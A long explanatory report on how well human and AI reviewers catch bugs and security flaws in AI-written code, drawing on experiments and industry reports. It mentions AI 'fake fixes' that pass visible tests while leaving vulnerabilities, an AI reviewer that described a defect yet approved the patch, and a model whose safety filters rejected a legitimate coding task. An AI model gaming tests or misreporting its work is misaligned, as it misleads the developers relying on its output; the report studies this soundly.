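CodeRabbit classified these issues by its own scheme, and it sells a tool that looks for such issues, so it had an interest in finding many of them. It also counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so longer AI pull requests could produce a gap even if the code was equally good. Undisclosed AI use in the "human" group would narrow the gap. The issues were found in proposed changes, and reviewers may have caught many of them. The counts suggest that reviewers of AI-written code have more to find, but they don't measure how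 much reviewers miss.

Human code does not do better in every comparison. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three AI models. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and leftover debugging code. The human code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeRabbit, which attributes many of the readability problems it found to AI ignoring a project's own conventions, since simple code can still fit badly into the program around it.

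### Why careful reading may fail

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI removes a safeguard programmers rarely notice. Someone who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But once an AI's change has passed the tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding the code, while wrongly believing that they do. Psychologists have found that people greatly overestimate how well they could explain the workings of everyday devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. Spinellis suspects the same is true of code.

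AI's mistakes may also be harder to see. A colleague who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing a person's mistake. Language models produce likely sequences of text, so even their faulty code tends to look right. But the faulty discount-code line also looked right when a human developer wrote it. The argument is plausible but untested, and Spinellis offers no measurements to show that AI's errors are harder to spot.

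A reviewer who finds something strange in a colleague's code can ask about it or assume there was a reason, but AI-written code has no author to question. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that odd code by a person suggests "there's probably a reason behind it", whereas in an AI-written function it immediately seems strange. That suspicion is useful when there is no good reason for the odd code, but when there is one, the reviewer has to work it out, and the colleague who asked for the code may not know it either. Attaching the prompt helps by showing what the colleague wanted, but it often doesn't show why the AI chose one approach over another.

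At the avionics reviewers' pace, a change of 1,000 lines would take nearly five hours to read. Few reviewers have that much time, and their attention fades well before then. In *First Come First Served*, 61% of participants found the corner case when the file containing it came first in the change, but only 36% did when that file came last. They kept the first file on screen for about eight and a half minutes on average and the last for about six. File order had a smaller effect on whether they found the missing break, and that effect could have been due to chance. Most participants didn't think the order had affected them.

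The researchers saw the same pattern in open-source projects, where files received fewer comments the later they appeared in a pull request. *Does Order Matter?* also cites earlier findings that reviewers are less effective on larger changes. These findings aren't specific to AI, but they may matter more now that many teams report larger pull requests.

The clearest evidence that automated output can narrow a reviewer's attention comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Developers in the study reviewed some programs from scratch and others with a ChatGPT review attached, which they could edit and add to. ChatGPT had found 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers' final reviews covered a median of 50%, whether they started from ChatGPT's review or from scratch.

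Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments added very little of their own. If they had kept everything it found and caught half of what it missed, they would have found about 71% of the issues. They mostly stayed on the lines ChatGPT had commented on, while developers without its help collectively covered more of the code. Their reviews also looked more thorough, averaging 11.8 issues compared with 7.7 for the unaided reviews, but many of the extra issues were minor.

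The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024. A better AI review would raise the starting figure, but it might also make reviewers less inclined to look for problems the AI missed. The researchers suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

Khojah's participants seem to have reacted the opposite way, since they spent more time on code they thought an AI had written. The two results are compatible, because reviewers are suspicious of work labeled as AI-written but take a finished list of problems as a sign that most of the searching has been done. A reviewer in 2026 may well see both the label and the list in the same pull request, or may not know that AI wrote the code.

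Developers who leave most of their programming to agents get less practice at writing and debugging code, so their reviews could get worse. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites research by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. If that still holds, no new procedure would fully make up for reviewers who know less.

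Experience may matter less than this suggests. In *First Come First Served*, people with more years of programming or reviewing were not clearly better at finding either error. Knowledge of the particular program may matter more, and even a veteran can lose it by no longer working on the program directly. A team might not notice this decline for a long time, because code with a missed error looks correct until a customer finds the error.

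### Reasons for less pessimism

Reviewers missed about half of the planted errors even before AI wrote any of the code, so a team whose reviewers pay less attention is weakening a safeguard that was already imperfect. Monperrus cites this weak record as part of the case for replacing most human review. For the same reason, a fair test of how well people review AI-written code would compare their results with what reviewers caught before, not with an ideal reviewer who catches everything.

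AI may also make fewer errors. In METR's study, maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If models keep improving, reviewers could miss a larger share of the errors and still let fewer through. But better code could weaken review further, because reviewers who rarely find errors may stop looking carefully.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats the instability as temporary. It expects most organisations to perform worse for a while after they adopt AI, and then better than before. Part of this dip is a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI's output. The report recommends automated testing to shorten the dip, but says nobody can predict how deep it will be or how long it will last. DORA has seen similar dips with other new practices, but it presents this one as an expectation. Its surveys linked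 AI adoption to instability in both 2024 and 2025, which is too short a period to show whether the problem is temporary.

### How many errors escape?

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose a team merges N changes in a month, and a share p of them contain an error that the automated tests have missed. People review a share r of the changes and catch a share d of the errors in the ones they review. The number of escaped defects is then:

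N × p × (1 − r × d)

The figures in this example are invented. Before adopting AI, a team makes 100 changes, 10 of which contain an error. People review 90% of the changes, so on average they see 9 of the errors. They catch half of those, or 4.5, and the other 5.5 of the 10 errors reach users.

After adopting AI, the team makes 150 changes with the same error rate, so 15 contain an error. People now review only 65% of the changes and catch 40% of the errors in those, which comes to 3.9 errors. That is fewer than before, even though there are more to find, and the other 11.1 reach users. The table separates the causes.

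| Invented scenario | N | p | r | d | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| More changes, same review | 150 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 8.3 |
| People also review a smaller share | 150 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 10.1 |
| They also catch fewer errors | 150 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 11.1 |
| People review everything, as well as before | 150 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
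| Weaker review, but half the error rate | 150 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 5.6 |

About half of the increase comes from the number of changes alone. At some companies, the number of changes has grown more than it did for this imaginary team. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in changes led Spotify to re-examine its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to undo bad releases. If the imaginary team doubled its changes to 200 and reviewed them as before, 11 errors would escape, almost as many as in the scenario with weaker review.

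Reviewing more changes would only partly solve the problem. If people reviewed all 150 changes and still caught half of the errors, they would miss 7.5, compared with 5.5 before the team used AI. To get back to 5.5 by review alone, they would have to catch about 63% of the errors across all 150 changes, which is better than most people managed in the experiments. Halving the error rate would bring the number of missed errors almost as low without any improvement in review.

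The formula treats all changes alike, but real teams don't. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed far more often than their bug fixes. If a team reviews the changes most likely to contain serious errors, fewer of those errors will escape than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that a team can set r and d separately, but reviewers have limited hours, so reviewing more changes leaves less time for each. Suppose the team responds to the 11.1 escaped defects by telling everyone to read faster, and the share of changes reviewed (r) rises from 65% back to 90%. If the share of errors caught in those reviews (d) falls from 40% to below about 29%, more errors will reach users than before.

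## Do people catch the security flaws in AI-written code?

Software with a security flaw usually works for customers who use it as its developer intended, so they don't notice the flaw until somebody uses the software in another way. Reviewers found only about half of the errors planted in ordinary code, and they may do worse with vulnerabilities, since very few of the review comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample concerned security.

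Suppose the online shop wants a page where customers can look up their invoices. A developer asks an AI for a page that shows an invoice when given its number. In simplified form, the AI's code has two lines:

```
invoice = find_invoice(number)
show(invoice)
```

A customer who opens invoice 1047 sees what she bought. The tests log in as a customer, request one of her invoices and check the amount, and they pass. But if she changes 1047 to 1048 in the web address, she sees a stranger's name, address and order. The page needs another line between those two:

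```
if invoice.customer != logged_in_customer: refuse()
```

The AI may leave out a line of code needed for security, the developer may submit the change without adding it, and the reviewer may not notice the omission. Researchers have to measure these three failures separately. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, warns that people easily go from saying that AI generates insecure code to saying that it makes developers ship more of it. Developers reject or rewrite many of an AI's flawed suggestions, so the second claim needs its own evidence.

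### How often AI writes vulnerable code

The best-known figure for vulnerabilities in AI-written code comes from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks based on a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced had vulnerabilities, according to Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. The tasks were ones where a dangerous mistake was easy to make, and they tested only the first version of Copilot, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of Copilot's everyday code was vulnerable.

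Veracode, which sells security-testing tools, gets a similar figure for current models. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate on its security tests is 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, with scores ranging from 50% for Qwen3.7-max to 68% for GPT-5.5. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the prompts didn't mention security, and the company tested the models without an agent's tools or human review.

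*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found progress, whereas Veracode concludes that security has stalled. The researchers asked each of 32 models from seven developers for 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks, again without mentioning security. They then ran and attacked all 380,800 programs. Every developer's newest models produced more code that was both working and secure than its oldest models in the study. Even so, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the programs from the newest flagship models worked but failed the security test.

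These results are compatible because Veracode's average covers models from many AI developers, and it can stay flat while each developer's models improve if newcomers start from a lower level. The two tests also use different tasks. Not every new model improves on the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote programs that ran user-supplied text as code, a mistake that had almost disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), two static analysis tools found nothing wrong with 47% of first drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 35% of those by the newer Sonnet 5.

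Unlike models that answer once, coding agents can test and revise their work, but most of their working solutions were still insecure in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks asked for a missing function, whole files or a large part of a program, and the instructions described only what the software should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the software worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked, but only 16% to 25% were both working and secure. Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

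| Test | What the AI wrote | How the testers looked for flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Answers to 80 tasks | The company's own security tests | 56% passed on average |
| Surikov | Python code for 26 prompts | Two static analysis tools | 31% to 54% of first drafts had no findings |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Single functions for 119 tasks | Attacks on the running program | 13% to 28% worked but were insecure (newest flagships) |
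| Wu and colleagues | Functions, files and large parts of programs | Attacks on the running program | 16% to 25% worked and were secure |

### Why the rates differ so much

Both tests that used attacks included GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 13% of its programs worked but were insecure, compared with about 64% in the one by Wu and colleagues. Neither set of prompts mentioned security, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

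Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, favouring vulnerabilities in large projects whose fixes had touched many lines and files. Every task started from a mistake that developers had made, so the original code would have scored zero on all of them. An agent that gets 25% of these tasks right is therefore not necessarily less careful than a person, but agents do repeat many of the same mistakes. When the researchers' security experts examined failed attempts, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's old code from memory, including the vulnerability. Fable 5 also failed some attempts because Anthropic's safety filters rejected the task.

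Results are much better on easier tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced code that was both working and secure 87% of the time on 48 tasks. None of these percentages shows how much of a company's own AI-written code is vulnerable, because researchers chose tasks that offer chances for a security mistake, and most everyday changes offer fewer.

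*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sajadi and colleagues that compared human and AI fixes for the same set of more than 20,000 problem reports in open-source projects. Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced roughly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers. However, Llama 3.3 is much weaker than the agents developers use in 2026.

The number of flaws found also depends on the detection method. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an early test of Copilot in which CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, found the expected weakness in 18% of the samples, while people inspecting the same code by hand found it in 74%. Surikov used CodeQL and one other tool, so some of the drafts he counted as clean may have had flaws that neither tool could detect. Attacking the running program avoids false alarms but can also miss flaws. *Coding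 Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that a successful attack proves a vulnerability exists, while a failed one shows only that this particular attack doesn't work.

### The flaws AI avoids and the ones it leaves in

AI does well when there is a standard way to write the safe version. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, such as a search box, and the program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command. In Veracode's tests, models did this or something equally safe 83% of the time. They passed only 15% of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in the browsers of other people who view a page. To prevent that, the program has to treat text as dangerous wherever it appears on a page, and the code that displays the text may be far from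 the code that received it.

Wu and colleagues found a similar divide. The six agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of the tasks about memory errors, which a programmer can usually prevent with a check beside the risky line. They did so in 18% of the tasks about access control (who may do what) and in less than 1% of the tasks where the program had to withhold information. For the last two kinds of task, the safe behaviour depends on a policy that the instructions never stated.

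The invoice page has this problem. The developer asked for a page that shows an invoice by its number but didn't specify that customers may see only their own invoices, and the AI wrote exactly what was requested. Many human developers would take that rule for granted, but an AI that treats the request as complete has no reason to add it.

More testing by the agent doesn't necessarily catch security flaws. In one of the tasks from Wu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports files from an archive. It read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines, created 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The finished code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests, because it trusted whatever instructions an uploaded file contained. Kimi-K3's own checks had covered only the behaviour that the task instructions described.

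Asking for secure code helps some models. Wu and colleagues reran all the tasks on four of the agents with one added sentence that asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 25% to 46%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18% to 19%. Even with the reminder, the agents almost never worked out which information to withhold. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, a similar request made Claude Code's programs more secure, but fewer of them worked, so the share that were both secure and working rose only from 87% to 88%.

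Telling the AI what to protect against works better than asking for security in general, according to several studies that Surikov reviews. For the invoice page, the developer could write "customers may see only their own invoices" in her request. But she would have to think of that rule first, and if she had, she would probably also have noticed that the code didn't enforce it.

Safer libraries can prevent security flaws without relying on anyone to remember a precaution. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied code that checks signed login tokens, which websites use to recognise users. Among programs that otherwise worked, 73% of those written in Go had the targeted flaw, compared with 4% of those in Python. The same models wrote both, but Python's library requires the programmer to state which signing method to accept before it reads a token, so the models nearly always stated it.

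### Do people write less secure code with AI?

A developer can correct an AI's mistakes before anyone else sees the code, or accept flaws she would never have written herself. Five studies have tested what happens when people write code with an AI, and their results appear to conflict. The four older studies are by Perry et al., Sandoval et al., Asare et al. and Serafini et al. The fifth is by Jost et al., who also describe some of the older studies, as do Biolo et al.

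| Study | Participants | AI tool | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 47 students and professionals | An OpenAI Codex model | Security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Less secure code on four of five tasks, with more confidence in it |
| Sandoval | 58 students | Another OpenAI Codex model | A shopping list in C | Serious security bugs at most 10% more frequent |
| Asare | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot | Two programs in C | More secure code on the harder task, no difference on the easier one |
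| Serafini | 76 people | ChatGPT, altered to give bad advice | A task with a security choice | Warnings did not stop people from relying on it |
| Jost | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Gemini, free or paid | A website in Python | Slightly more secure code, possibly by chance |

Perry and Sandoval may disagree because their tasks were very different. The age of the models doesn't explain it, since both used OpenAI's Codex models from the same period. Sandoval's participants wrote in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and can easily make dangerous mistakes. Sandoval points out that people made many such mistakes with or without AI, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. He also warns that the results might differ for websites, and that "no worse" does not mean safe. Perry's tasks covered three languages and a wider range of security problems, so AI suggestions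 could mislead people in more ways.

The studies were also small. With 25 participants, a few unusually careful or careless people can change the result. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) found that results in this field vary a lot with study design, and proposed a common method for comparisons.

The study by Jost and colleagues is the largest of the five and the most useful for seeing where AI helps. They hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to build a website where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Gemini, and one used the paid version. They told all the developers to pay attention to security. They then checked the 138 working websites for five kinds of security flaw and gave a point for each kind the developer had avoided.

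The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. Chance could produce differences of that size, so the researchers concluded that Gemini had no significant effect. On average, all three groups avoided fewer than half of the flaws.

| Flaw | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe storage of passwords | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
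| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 76% |
| Too little checking of what users enter | 83% | 84% |
| No protection against forged requests | 96% | 95% |

People using Gemini stored passwords more safely, a clear improvement that the total score obscures. On the published figures, the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with five flaws to compare. Safe password storage, like protection from SQL injection, has a standard method, and Gemini evidently supplied it to people who would not have used it on their own.

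Forged requests are closer to the invoice problem. In this attack, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command, such as one to delete all her links. The site needs an extra check that the user meant to send it. Almost everyone left that check out, including 96% of the people who worked without AI, even though the researchers had told them to think about security. People overlook missing protections in their own code too, and AI didn't make them any better or worse at noticing them.

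An AI seems to draw people toward the kind of code it usually writes, an explanation that fits all five studies reasonably well. This makes their code more secure when the AI's usual code is better than theirs, less secure when it is worse, and changes little when both make the same mistake. Serafini and colleagues tested the harmful case directly, with a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated method of protecting passwords that attackers can break quickly. Participants still relied on its advice despite warnings and changes to how they prompted it. The experiment didn't measure how often an ordinary AI gives such advice, and current models should give it much less often than the altered one.

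The effect of AI assistants on security also depends on what they replace. Jost and colleagues cite an older experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues with 54 Android developers, in which those who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. AI may therefore improve security if it replaces copying from a forum, but weaken it if it replaces reading the manual.

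More experienced programmers wrote more secure code in Jost's study, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Several said they had tested Gemini's suggestions or compared them with what they knew. Experience with security brought no clear benefit, perhaps because it could mean anything from a short course to a job at a security company. One participant accepted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to know whether it was insecure, so reading it more slowly would not have helped them catch a flaw.

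### Two experiments with security patches

Two experiments from 2026 examine how people judge code that is supposed to remove a vulnerability. Biolo and colleagues studied whether AI makes people more likely to submit a "fake fix", which passes the tests visible to the developer but leaves the underlying flaw in place. For example, a programmer who knows that a test attacks the invoice page by requesting invoice 1048 could block only that number. The test would pass, but every other invoice would remain exposed.

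Biolo and colleagues therefore prepared two sets of tests for each vulnerable program, one visible to participants and one hidden. The visible tests checked whether the program worked and tried one attack, and participants could run them as often as they liked. After participants submitted their patch, the hidden tests tried to exploit the flaw in other ways. Each participant repaired some programs with AI and some without it.

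In June 2026 the researchers published this plan and the results of a pilot with eight doctoral students. The students had 20 minutes per program and used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the tests of whether the program worked | 9 | 8 |
| Also passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
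| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The researchers had predicted more fake fixes with AI. The pilot results point the other way, but two cases are far too few to support a conclusion. The researchers planned a full experiment with 60 freelancers and 30 minutes per program. The pilot participants' comments are more worrying than the numbers, because they said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and trusted the AI's output without checking it much.

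The evidence is stronger that AI produces fake fixes when nobody supervises it. VulnRepairEval, a 2025 test cited by Biolo and colleagues, counted a repair only if the original attack stopped working. The best of 12 models repaired 5 of 23 real vulnerabilities in Python programs. Newer models would probably do better, but the test shows why a developer who asks an AI for a security patch should repeat the attack as well as run the ordinary tests.

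*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), the other experiment, tested whether people turn against a patch when they are told that an AI wrote it. The participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, they chose the better of two patches. AI models had written both patches, and both worked, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them change their choice.

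The researchers analyzed 372 choices by 93 people, after excluding those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks. Participants abandoned their chosen patch 17% of the time when the researchers attributed it to an AI, and 6% of the time when they attributed it to a person. The researchers assigned these labels independently of which patch each person had chosen, so the quality of the patches can't explain the difference.

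Most people didn't change their minds, however, and 73% of the explanations they gave afterwards didn't mention who had written the patch. The students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases under either label. That is too few cases to rule out bias, but it suggests that any bias among them was not very large.

### Distrust and detection

Iannone's participants showed distrust, but that doesn't mean they could detect flaws. Abandoning a sound patch because of its label did not improve security. The experiment can't show whether the same people would have recognised a bad patch, because the researchers had removed the bad ones.

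An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an AI writes 100 pages for the shop, and 20 of them don't check who may see the information. A reviewer who distrusts AI sends back 30 pages at random. On average, she stops 6 flawed pages and delays 24 sound ones. Her colleague has no opinion about AI but recognises a missing check half the time. He sends back 10 pages, all of them flawed, so he stops more vulnerabilities with a third as many rejections.

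Distrust can still help if it makes a reviewer look for flaws. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, people spent more time on code that they thought an AI had written. But spending longer on the two lines of the invoice page won't necessarily reveal the problem, because both lines are correct. The flaw is a missing permission check, which doesn't appear in the diff, so the reviewer has to ask who is allowed to open the page and compare the answer with what the code does.

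Passing tests may make people even less likely to consider security. When Iannone and colleagues asked people why they had preferred a patch, students mentioned security in 49% of their answers and professionals in only 27%. The researchers suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew both patches had passed the relevant tests, and so concentrated on code quality. This is a guess, since the study included only 14 professionals. Relying on the tests would be reasonable in that experiment, where they covered the vulnerability, but dangerous with the invoice page, where they didn't.

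A team can expose a missing access check with a test that attempts something users shouldn't be able to do. For example, the test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice, and pass only if the application denies access. The reviewer still has to notice when such a test is missing, which is easier if the team expects one for every page that shows personal information. She doesn't have to be suspicious of AI to ask for the test, and she would catch the same mistake in a colleague's code.

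### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Some flaws in AI-written code have already done harm. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 account by Archibald and Kaplan of agent-written software that stored secret keys in readable form or had broken login systems. Attackers exploited some of these flaws. It is much harder to say how many published vulnerabilities come from AI-written code.

A vulnerability reported in a widely used program usually gets an entry in a public catalogue, which describes the flaw and the affected versions. The entry doesn't normally record who or what wrote the faulty code. An investigator has to find the change that introduced the flaw, which may be years old, and then look for signs that an AI wrote it.

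Those signs are often missing, as they were from about two thirds of the agents' changes at Manji's startup. If developers everywhere marked AI's work as rarely as that startup did, and unmarked changes were as likely to be flawed as marked ones, then 100 vulnerabilities found in marked changes would mean about 300 in total. Any count of vulnerabilities traced to AI is therefore a minimum, and it can grow just because more developers label their AI-written code.

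Even a clear marker may not show who caused the flaw. An agent may copy a vulnerable pattern that a person wrote elsewhere in the project, or a developer may delete a check from safe AI-written code. With the invoice page, an investigator could reasonably blame the AI for leaving out the ownership check, the developer for never asking for it, or the reviewer for approving the page without it.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking for weaknesses in code labeled as AI-written instead of waiting for reports. Surikov cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe that found at least one detectable weakness in about 12% of 7,703 GitHub files whose developers had credited an AI tool. That is far below the rates in the tests of AI models, partly because those tests used tasks with an obvious chance to make a mistake. Developers may also have corrected some flaws before publishing the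 files. But attackers can't exploit every detectable weakness, and a scan would probably miss an invoice page that lacks an ownership check.

The catalogue also mainly records flaws in products that many people install. If the shop discovers that customers can read one another's invoices, it will probably fix its website without creating a public entry. Companies build many such private systems with AI, so flaws in them are likely to be missing from the count.

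A rising count of vulnerabilities traced to AI wouldn't show that AI writes worse code than people, either. Veracode reports that AI writes roughly half of all new code in organisations that have adopted it, so about half of new vulnerabilities there should trace back to AI even if its code is as safe as people's. To find out whether it is less safe, investigators would have to know how much code AI and people each wrote, and compare changes in which both had the same opportunity to make a dangerous mistake.

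## Can AI reviewers and automated tests replace a person reading every line?

People miss about half of the errors in the code they review, and many teams now produce changes faster than anyone can read them closely. Some companies have added AI reviewers that read every change, and a few have stopped requiring a person to read some changes. An AI reviewer can help people by finding errors they would have missed, but to replace them it must also find the errors they would have caught, which researchers have measured much less often.

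### How an AI reviewer works

When the online shop's developer opens a pull request for the invoice page, an AI reviewer receives the diff and can open the rest of the codebase. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a process in which several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. The agent looking for security flaws might open the shop's other customer pages, find that they all check who is logged in, and flag the lack of that check on the invoice page as a possible problem. A second step compares each possible problem with what the code does and drops false alarms. The tool then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and attaches comments to the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. A reviewing agent can also run the project's tests if the team allows it,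 though most projects run them separately.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, built an AI reviewer that can approve or block a change, which Anthropic's tool never does. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that collects findings from up to seven specialist AI reviewers. The agent approves a change with a single minor warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the change if it finds anything critical. An engineer can override it by commenting "break glass".

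Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes, and engineers overrode it on 288 of them (0.6%). The low rate shows that engineers generally accepted the system's decisions, but not how many errors it missed, because a wrongly approved change needs no override.

Cloudflare first tried AI code review by giving one model the diff and asking it to find bugs, which produced many vague suggestions and imaginary errors. The results improved when the company also told its AI reviewers what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The system now averages about 1.2 findings per review. Engineers are more likely to read a short list, but reviewers told to ignore unlikely problems will also miss some real ones.

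### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

AI does best when someone gives it a short piece of code and asks about security. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) collected code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, ran static analysis on it and confirmed the vulnerabilities by hand. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 vulnerabilities and repaired 17. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found between 44 and 46 of 56, and repaired between 42 and 44. Detection and repair rates rose from a little over 50% to between 75% and 82% in about a year. The second set was larger, so some of the rise may come from easier flaws. Both sets also leave out any flaw that static analysis missed.

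In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested whether models recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote. They used a tool from Cobalt AI, the security company they founded, to prove mathematically that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. They then asked the model that had written each piece to review its security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. All five models were fairly old by the time the study appeared in April 2026. Because every sample was vulnerable, the test did not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

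Reviewing a whole pull request is harder, because the reviewer has to find the problem among many harmless lines without knowing what kind it is. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that somebody later reported. The best two systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. Both systems criticised and revised their own first drafts, which improved the results of every model tested. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the bugs, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it found.

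The third that AI reviewers caught isn't directly comparable with the half that people catch in experiments, because the errors are different. The projects had merged all 174 pull requests, so anyone who reviewed them had missed the bug. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly estimates that AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Those bugs had also escaped whatever checks the company had at the time.

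In the invented team that adopted AI and reviewed its code less carefully, 11.1 errors a month reached users. An AI reviewer that caught a third of them would help a good deal, reducing that to 7.4, but this is still more than the 5.5 that reached users before the team used AI. The improvement would be smaller if people checked less carefully because an AI was also checking, as the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews seem to have done.

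Neither figure shows how well an AI reviewer would catch the errors that people catch. The closest test concerns instruction files, plain-language documents that tell coding agents how to work in a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised in past reviews of these files. They then gave the same changes to three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had access to the full codebase. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. People often asked whether an instruction was true, complete or necessary, while the AI reviewers commented much more on structure.

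Those percentages probably exaggerate the gap for ordinary code, because the tools were designed to find bugs in programs and the files contained prose. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the concerns a second person would have raised, and two people reviewing the same document rarely write the same comments. But *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which compares AI reviews with issues that people raised about code, also found that AI and human reviewers often focus on different things. This supports using both rather than replacing one with the other.

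### False alarms and ignored warnings

AI reviewers also report problems that don't exist. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, Belozerov and colleagues describe models that reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file with a single harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct code and accepted faulty code, and that more detailed instructions could make them report more faults in correct code.

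Companies report much lower rates of false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), its engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The true share is probably higher, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The announcement also says that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the tool, so the tool evidently commented on many changes that human reviewers would have passed without substantive comment.

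An AI reviewer may describe an error and still accept the change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those cases its review had described the defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. An automated system that used only the verdict would have merged those 16 patches, but a person who read the reviews could have stopped them.

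### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

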